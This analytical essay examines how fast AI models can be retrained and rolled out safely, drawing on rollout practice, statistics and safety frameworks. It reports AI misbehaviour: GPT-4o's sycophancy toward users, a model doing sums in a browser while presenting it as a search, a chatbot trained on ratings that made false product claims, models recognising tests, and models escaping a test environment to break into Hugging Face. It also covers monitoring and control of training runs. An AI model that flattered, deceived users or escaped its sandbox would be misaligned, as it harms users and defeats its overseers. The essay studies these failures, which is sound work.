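In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Amazon's cloud business described how long it usually waits between stages of a rollout (AWS, 2021). New code goes first to a single machine or a similarly small slice of the service, which handles at most 10% of a region's requests, and stays there for at least an hour. It then spreads through one quiet region, and AWS waits at least 12 more hours before going further. The code goes next to a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of it, and then to larger groups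 of regions, with at least two to four hours between groups. A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days.

Nobody needs to watch the rollout. An alarm tracks failed requests, slow responses and other signs of trouble, and if it goes off, the system restores the previous version, often before the engineer on call has begun to investigate. The new version advances only if the waiting period passes without an alarm. It may also have to handle a minimum number of requests, such as 100 uses of a particular function.

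AWS's example has five groups of regions, and the minimum waits between them add up to only about a day. The remaining days presumably come from further waits within each region and from a rule that rollouts start only in working hours, when engineers can respond quickly. AWS shortens the waits for urgent changes, such as security fixes, after a review by its most senior engineers.

One good reason to wait at least a day is that usage varies with the time of day. As del Amo Casado explains in *Advancing safe deployment practices*, Microsoft's cloud service Azure sets its waits so that a change is tested under the full range of use, from office workers in the morning to gamers in the evening. The wait should also depend on how long a task takes. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers, recommends a trial at least as long as one unit of work. That is a few seconds for a web page,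 but if a coding agent's tasks take ten hours, a one-hour trial will end before the first task does.

AWS moves the next set of changes into a stage as soon as the previous set leaves it, so a team can still release several times a day.

### How many conversations are enough

The arithmetic is the same as for benchmarks. A developer that sees no failure in n conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million conversations. That takes about seven hours at 10 million test conversations a day, or 30 days at 100,000 a day.

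This assumes that the developer recognises every failure that occurs. If monitoring catches only a fraction r of failures, the limit becomes 3/(rn), and if it catches none, no number of conversations is enough. With r at 1%, ruling out the one-in-a-million failure takes 300 million conversations, or 30 days even at 10 million a day.

An A/B test answers a slightly different question, which is whether something that already happens has become more or less common. The number of observations needed in each group is roughly

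n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measurement and δ is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Suppose users rate half of all answers as good, so that σ² is 0.25, and the developer wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. Each group then needs 0.25 × 16/0.005², or 160,000 observations. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many.

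The observations also have to be independent, but ratings from the same person tend to be alike. If each user supplies m ratings with a correlation of ρ between them, those ratings count as only m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten ratings with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8, so the test would need about 88,000 users per group rather than 16,000.

These numbers are small for a large company. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Even if each rating came from a different user, the two groups together would have included only about one user in 1,600. A product with 10,000 users could not run the same test. Large providers seldom have too few cases, and are more likely to lack a measurement that detects the failure or enough time for a slow effect to appear.

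### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o is the best-documented example of a missing measurement. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check.

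Automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company tried a handful of candidate versions on users, and that users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day.

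The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly sycophancy was identified as the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI went ahead with HH because its numbers were good, despite a few people's unease.

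The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and took two days, much faster than AWS's usual pace for ordinary software. Users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly because it needed no retraining. The full rollback began on Monday and took a day because the company had to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would probably follow later that day, Fortune reported.

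OpenAI said it would block launches over bad behaviour, add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it trained on feedback.

A longer A/B test would probably have made things worse. The fault itself was making people like HH more and come back to it more often, so a longer test would have given OpenAI more precise evidence of both. Full release helped by producing a different kind of evidence, a large number of people describing the problem in their own words. This somewhat supports the view that real use is irreplaceable. But OpenAI's own testers had sensed the problem before the rollout, and a few thousand users might have been enough if someone had read their complaints. Acting on the testers' concerns or reading complaints from a small rollout would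 not have taken weeks.

The rollback also left a milder form of the fault in place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Reporting can't establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway. The more noticeable fault lasted about four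 days, but the milder one remained for more than four months, until OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with the less flattering GPT-5 in August.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to get some of the evidence a rollout would provide without exposing users to the new model. Software takes recent conversations with the current model and has the new model replace the last answer in each. Another AI model then checks the new answers for bad behaviour. With more computing power, the developer can test more conversations without waiting for users to have them.

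Replay also partly solves the problem of models recognising tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For traditional tests, the figure was almost 100%.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts made this way with what happened after release. Where the frequency of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The team had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search,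 and found 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a way to forecast rare failures with fewer queries. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the hundredth try, so the team estimates the probability p of a harmful answer for each query and converts it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, this score rises in roughly a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries grows, so the team can fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the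 actual risk. That is accurate enough to give a warning, but hardly enough to prove that a model is safe.

Replay would probably have drawn plenty of flattery from the faulty GPT-4o within hours, but OpenAI had no test that counted flattery as a failure. The company now also runs an automated search for kinds of misbehaviour it isn't already tracking. In a retrospective trial, this search found calculator hacking, the only new kind that appeared in ChatGPT during the period the trial covered. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because it is one success with a fairly common behaviour. Replay also generates only one answer in each conversation, so it can't show how a month of flattering answers affects a person.

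### Harms that take weeks to appear

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured effects of this kind in a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

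In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. At the average rate of change, the gap would still have been nearly 10 points at the end of the first week, so a one-week A/B test would have strongly favoured the relationship-seeking versions, even though they later lost most of their advantage.

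By contrast, attachment grew over the month. Participants rated each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and these ratings rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. An ordinary A/B test might miss this increase altogether, because its participants don't expect to lose the product. Four weeks of conversation brought no detectable benefit to participants' psychological or social health. The trial provides little evidence about severe crises or people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, because its participants were a cross-section of the public having short conversations.

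*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic model for three weeks rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral model, though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A quick preference test would therefore have favored the model whose users were less satisfied with their social contact after three weeks.

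Satisfaction fell by only a fifth of a standard deviation. Detecting a drop that small takes about 400 people in each group, according to the A/B formula (16/0.2²). A large chatbot company could recruit them in minutes but would still have to wait the three weeks.

Some effects may take longer still. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), about half of 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, and the rest for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly. It also left people feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, but these differences appeared only in a survey two weeks after the break ended. Almost 30% of participants didn't answer that survey, so the late effects are less certain.

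Severe harms can be both slow and rare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect an increase to 0.08%, an A/B test would need about 1.2 million users in each of two groups, a total of 0.3% of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. In April 2025, the only obstacle to such a test was that OpenAI wasn't looking for those signs.

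If every update had to wait for results like these, the cycle could not be shorter than about a month. A developer can avoid the wait by releasing the new version and keeping a small, randomly chosen group on the old one for several weeks. But if this study finds harm, nearly everyone has already been exposed. Frequent updates also make the results harder to interpret. With a release every 16 days, a four-week study ends after the next version is out. With an update every five hours, the study would cover about 134 updates, so the developer could learn that the model had become harmful without knowing which update caused it.

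Another option is to wait only when an update could plausibly affect how people relate to the model. Teaching a coding assistant a function's new name is unlikely to do that, but a new reward based on users' approval warrants more caution. However, developers have to recognise the risky updates in advance, and OpenAI had expected the April update to be "fairly subtle".

### Whether faster rollback makes shorter stages safe

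Some engineers would rather catch and fix bad changes quickly than roll out every change more slowly. According to Google's guide, releasing a change everywhere at once might be acceptable if the company can detect and fix defects quickly. Slack, the workplace messaging company, found that changes to the servers behind its web application caused more incidents than changes to any other part of its system. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025), a summary of the company's account, Slack aimed to detect and reverse a bad change automatically within 10 minutes, and before it had reached 10% of its machines. Results improved greatly once rollback was automatic.

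A simple model shows when this works. Let F be the number of people a fault would harm each day after a full release, s the share of users who have the new version, and k the number of visible cases it takes to recognise the fault. If d is the delay before a harm becomes visible and r is the time a rollback takes, both in days, the number of people harmed is about

k + s × F × (d + r)

Suppose F is 100, k is 3 and a rollback takes 10 minutes. If the harm is visible immediately, a full release harms about four people and the developer knows within an hour. Starting with 1% of users harms about three people instead of four, but the three cases take three days to appear. Here the engineers are right, and a slow rollout wastes time. If the harm instead takes three weeks to become visible, a full release harms about 2,100 people, while a release to 1% of users harms about 24. A faster rollback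 would barely change either figure.

The GPT-4o update falls between these cases. An instant rollback on Monday would have saved about one of the four days, while an alarm that detected flattery on the first day would have saved nearly all of them.

Rollback also restores only the model. If an agent has deleted a customer's files, returning to the old weights won't recover them. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo people's attachment to it, either. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own copies when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Their protests had already saved the model once. For those users, removing the model was itself a harm, and a faster rollback would only have caused it sooner.

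## How soon the data shows whether an answer was good

Cursor can retrain Composer every five hours only because users react to its edits within an hour. If users needed a month to find out whether an answer had helped them, no amount of traffic would make a five-hour cycle possible. The dispute over whether a retraining cycle can take only hours is therefore partly about how soon useful training data arrives.

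Two waits determine this. One is the time needed to gather enough cases. The other is the outcome delay, the time between a model's action and the moment anyone can tell whether it was good. If D is the outcome delay, n the number of judged cases the developer needs and r the number it gets per day, then

collection time ≥ D + n/r

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 judged cases and its users generate 10 million cases a day. If users judge each answer immediately, collection takes about 15 minutes. If the reward depends on whether code is still in a project after 30 days, collection takes 30 days and about 15 minutes, and having ten times as many users would shorten that by only about 13 minutes.

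The developer can still release updates during the 30 days, and after that it gets new results every day. But each update is then trained on what the model did a month earlier. At Cursor's pace, the version that wrote the code would be up to 144 updates behind the current one, while the largest policy lag in the training experiments described earlier was 16.

Cursor's outcome delay will probably grow as its agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become "less frequent but also crisper", because the user will judge a finished task instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback reduces n, the number of cases needed. That helps a small product a good deal, but Cursor already has enough traffic to collect cases quickly, so the longer delay probably matters more for it.

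Other kinds of work have much longer delays. The sales figures draw on *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on those platforms last three days to three months, and Airbnb's pricing experiments usually last four months. The legal and laboratory figures are rough estimates.

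| Work | Early sign | Later outcome | Likely outcome delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code edit | The user keeps it, within an hour | It still works after other people have changed the program | Weeks to months |
| Legal filing | A senior lawyer approves it, within days | The court rules | Months, or more than a year with an appeal |
| Sales campaign | People click, within hours | People buy, and come back | Weeks to four months |
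| Laboratory experiment | An instrument gives a reading, within hours or days | Cells grow, and a second laboratory gets the same result | Weeks to a year |

Slow work often produces few cases as well. A law firm that makes 1,000 filings a year would need a century to produce 100,000, so a developer would have to combine data from many firms or find a method that learns from far fewer examples.

### Early signs that predict the outcome

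The usual way to avoid a long wait for an outcome is to measure something that appears sooner and predicts it. Statisticians call this a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method has three steps, and a coding assistant can illustrate them. First, the developer takes old records that include both the early signs and the eventual outcome, and fits a formula to them. Let A be 1 if the user kept an edit for an hour and B be 1 if the program passed its tests the next day, with both otherwise 0. The old records might give

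chance of surviving 30 days = 0.2 + 0.5A + 0.2B

Next, the developer runs a one-day A/B test of a new version, applies the formula to every edit in both groups, and compares the groups' average predictions. This gives an estimate of the change in survival after a day instead of a month. For example, if the new version raises the share of edits kept for an hour by 4 percentage points and the share that pass tests by 5, the predicted gain in survival is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 points.

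This works under three conditions. The two groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The relationship between early signs and survival in the old records must still hold. The new version must affect survival only through the early signs in the formula. The last condition is the hardest to meet. For example, the formula will wrongly predict an improvement if the new version writes code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain, because users will keep that code for an hour and delete it in the third week.

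Tests of the method have gone fairly well. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California and found that six quarters of data were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tested it on nine trials of aid programmes that measured outcomes 5 to 20 years later. On average it underestimated the benefits by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes helped.

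The closest evidence to a software release comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests of the company's recommendation algorithms with the results after 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but a rule that always answered "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no clear effect. The 14-day predictions identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the 63-day results, though they never favoured a change whose 63-day results showed harm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, and the shorter tests would leave room for more than that.

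The experts at the workshop also agreed that early and late effects are rarely opposite, but they named changes to the quality or relevance of content as one exception. Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals, including its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An update to a chatbot changes the quality of everything users read, so it may be more like this exception than like a typical website test.

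Training on a surrogate is also riskier than using one to choose between two finished versions. Sigerson and colleagues describe how a team might notice that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and start sending everyone a notification on day 7. Day-7 activity rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity. RL searches for such shortcuts over thousands of updates. The Netflix results therefore support using early signs to decide whether to release a checkpoint, but they are weak evidence that the same signs would make a safe reward.

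Some developers already build such predictions into training. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026) summarises a talk by General Reasoning, a company that works on tasks whose episodes could last weeks. The company trains a second model, called a value model, to estimate partway through an episode how well it will end. This lets training continue without the final result, but any error in the estimates becomes an error in the reward.

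### Simulated users and AI graders

A developer can also replace the people with AI models. One model plays the customer, replying in seconds at any hour, and another can grade the conversation as soon as it ends. But simulated people don't behave quite like real ones, and recent studies show that the difference can be large.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. Another model normally plays the customer. The team had 451 people play the customer on the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were too easy to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, for example, it was polite in 49% of its messages, compared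 with 15% for people, and hardly ever sent a short one. Simulated customers also gave more details at once and complained less when the agent made a mistake.

These habits do more damage in training than in testing, because an agent has no incentive to learn to ask for information that simulated users volunteer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that developers have begun to use simulated users in RL, and describes one that gave its phone number before the agent asked for it.

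The bias is hard to correct because it runs in both directions. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Better models may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, there was no reliable link between a model's general ability and how realistically it played a customer. When they told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, it improved in some respects, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

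AI graders have their own bias. In the same study, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the rating scale. The test's automatic check, which only tests whether the agent left the company's database in the right state, was also unreliable. Participants judged 33% of the conversations that passed the check to be failures or only partial successes, and they judged 71% of the conversations that didn't pass to be successes. The participants weren't always right, since a customer can't see the database, but a reward that differs from customers' judgments this often will teach an agent to pass the check.

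The same gap exists in programming. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted.

Even an unbiased grader can judge only what has happened so far. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed why this matters with a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers. They scored its real usefulness as 0 if the shopper bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed, and otherwise

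lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

Researchers trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. Satisfaction rose steadily, but real usefulness fell below zero, meaning shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for instance about the resolution of televisions. The researchers then had a model simulate what happened after the purchase, and the grader saw the simulation before giving a rating. With this change, satisfaction and usefulness rose together.

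Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be accurate, provided that the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation's errors. This is a promising way to estimate in seconds an outcome that would take weeks to observe. But the experiment used small, old models and a shop where a table listed every product's features. No such table exists for how judges will rule, so a model trained on simulated rulings might learn to persuade only the simulated judge. The developer wouldn't find out until courts had decided actual cases.

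### How long new training tasks take to make

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by building practice tasks with answers that software can check, but building the tasks also takes time. According to Reed, the company Mechanize says each of its training environments takes one engineer a week to build and targets one failure observed in a leading model. More engineers can build more environments at once, but the first one for a newly discovered kind of failure still takes a week.

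Experts are often scarcer than engineers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He describes making tasks that teach models to resist prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the text a model reads). The work requires excellent red-teamers, who are in limited supply. If a company tries to go too fast, McIntyre says, "you'll just produce slop." If a developer wants 600 such tasks, for example, and can find 20 people able to write one a week each, it will wait 30 weeks. Spending more money will shorten the wait only if it brings in more qualified people.

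The tasks also have to get harder as models improve, and willdepue writes in *A Stargate for Data* that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks for RL. AI can help most where answers are easy to check. In mathematics, it can write many problems, and the developer can keep only those with answers that software confirms. Cursor's 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 suggests how much AI can expand the supply of programming tasks. In fields where only an expert can recognise a good answer, an expert still has to read the tasks that AI drafts.

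Developers can build a stock of tasks in advance, so creating them lengthens the retraining cycle only when an update has to teach something the stock doesn't cover.

### Whether better learning methods would remove the wait

All these delays matter less if a model can learn from a few examples. This point is central to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which examines whether a shortage of data would stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI software and considers four possible obstacles.

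Today's models might need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought expects AI researchers working inside a data centre to invent methods that learn from as few examples as a person does. A method developed on digital tasks should also work on real-world ones. For example, a model trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method can master both. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months.

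The second obstacle is that training data can't keep growing exponentially. Forethought replies that software progress doesn't require such growth, because it means getting the same ability from less data and computation.

Forethought considers the other two real drawbacks. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, and once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples by itself. AI will also lose the benefit of human writing about its own field. Models understand current methods from millions of articles and programs, but when AI invents a new method, no such material will exist, and a few AI-written papers won't make up for that.

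Forethought argues that both obstacles lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If one step would have taken four months and the next one month, they might take six months and six weeks. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if these obstacles more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion, and guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year afterwards. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, when a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

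A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned whether the explosion could start at all before AI learns as efficiently as people. The reader argued that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning from few examples. Reed had made a broader case against this kind of forecast four months earlier. Reed argued that the data needed for most tasks doesn't exist, so learning from it more efficiently achieves nothing. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company but almost no step-by-step records of people doing it, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Some of the data can't exist in advance, because customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them a product. Reed also doubts that AI researchers could recognise a good general learning method without a varied set of real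 problems to test it on.

Forethought's recordings would address part of this problem, since they would capture people doing the work. Companies might refuse to share them, but Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a private model for each firm, though learning would be slower. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, developers would need months of footage before they could begin, and their first attempt wouldn't work.

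Another weakness of the plan is that recording a thousand lawyers for four months would capture three centuries of legal work but no results that took longer than four months to arrive. Old court records could fill much of this gap because they contain both filings and rulings. They would help a model match good lawyers, but they would not show whether a kind of argument that no lawyer had tried works better.

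A fixed delay also adds the same amount of time to every step, whereas the delays in Forethought's argument lengthen every step by the same proportion. If each step had to wait two months for real outcomes, the four-month step would take six months, the one-month step would take three, and no later step could take less than two. This is a minor problem for AI research, where many experiments give results within hours or days, so Forethought's conclusion is most convincing there. It is a much bigger problem in medicine, where, as Transformer points out, even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which drugs slow ageing.

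## Whether a small update must pass every check: company rules and government review

Companies and governments choose how long to review a new version before its release. How much the review lengthens the cycle depends mostly on which updates it covers. A 30-day review adds little to a base model that took a year to produce, but it would make a five-hour update take more than 30 days.

### Which updates OpenAI's rules cover

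OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs the release of models that might help kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them even during development.

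OpenAI has to run automated tests of these abilities on every frontier model it plans to release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept that the model is below the thresholds, call for safeguards, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If the model needs safeguards, a second report has to assess how well they work. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A new model might therefore need only the automated tests or have to wait months for a laboratory study.

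Most modified models face much less scrutiny. The framework applies to an update only if the updated model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. This includes incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Teaching a coding assistant the new name of a function would almost certainly be exempt. But the rule is somewhat circular, because a developer has to test an update to know whether it has brought an unexpected increase.

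OpenAI added in April 2025 that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. At the time, it believed that even its most advanced models were too weak to pose severe risks. The exemption no longer covers fine-tuned versions of its best models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to a report that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

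An update to one of these models can still rely on the safeguards report for the original. This is reasonable for safeguards outside the model, such as software that blocks dangerous requests, but harder to justify for the model's own refusals, because retraining changes the weights that produce them. A cautious developer would repeat the jailbreak tests even after an update unrelated to safety.

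The framework would probably not have delayed the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Flattery isn't one of the three areas it covers. A revision nine days before the rollout had also moved the risks of AI persuasion to other company policies, so only OpenAI's ordinary launch checks could have stopped the update.

One threshold concerns the speed of the cycle. An AI system can reach the Critical level for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (the framework's example is four weeks) and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company that used AI to produce major new models every four weeks could reach this threshold, but frequent narrow fixes wouldn't count as a generation of progress.

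OpenAI's rules also let it weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### Anthropic's rule for changes that add up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a rule for small changes that add up. Under version 2, which took effect in October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. (Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.) The original 2023 policy set the second limit at three months, but Anthropic lengthened it to avoid rushed testing.

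At the growth rates Epoch AI reports for computation and algorithms, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so it quadruples in about six months. A developer keeping up with the industry would therefore have needed a full assessment about twice a year under either limit, no matter how many updates it released in between.

Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports, which Anthropic committed to publish every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model affects the latest report's conclusions. A modest update needs no such explanation, so users may have had it for months before the next report. This suits rapid retraining, but it gives reviewers little chance to stop a bad update before release.

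### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI tightened its rules after a July incident in which its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it would extend its framework to better address the risks of training. It had already begun to require automated monitoring of all RL and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked. The monitoring makes training more expensive, but it need not lengthen the cycle if the developer has spare chips.

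Paperwork could add more time. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used by aviation and nuclear power companies. OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules.

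For a large run lasting several weeks, staff could write most of the documentation during earlier work. Daily retraining of a frontier model would be much harder to fit into such a rule, because each day's update might count as a new RL run. The developer would need one safety case that covered a series of similar runs and gave the conditions under which it would stop applying.

By November, OpenAI also required a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before public release. EconoTimes reports that the move to staff use depends on tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that some of these tests replay records of staff using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software can do much of this testing within hours. The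 move calls for caution mainly because staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

OpenAI then examines the alerts from staff use as evidence for the release decision, so the length of this stage depends partly on how long it takes to collect enough data. At 10,000 tasks a day, for example, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes three days. If the two reviews took another two days each, the whole sequence would add a week to the cycle.

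OpenAI accepts that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases. EconoTimes reports that the company has delayed some models, GPT-6.1 Astra among them, because satisfying its safety standards required more time. This is good evidence that the rules affect major models, but weaker evidence that they affect small updates, which reviewers have much less reason to hold back.

### Review by the US government

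President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. A draft had set the period at 90 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the voluntary tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that the White House finished the testing framework by its early August deadline. The White House did not publish the framework.

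Participation is voluntary, but the government had already shown that it could delay a release without legal power to do so. On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first, and would be "approving access customer by customer" in the meantime. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

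The preview reached only about 20 vetted partners before the Commerce Department cleared a wide release (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). The public launch date was 9 July (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*), 15 days after Altman spoke to staff. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff* (The News International, 2026) puts the start of restricted access in mid-June, which would make the wait more than three weeks.

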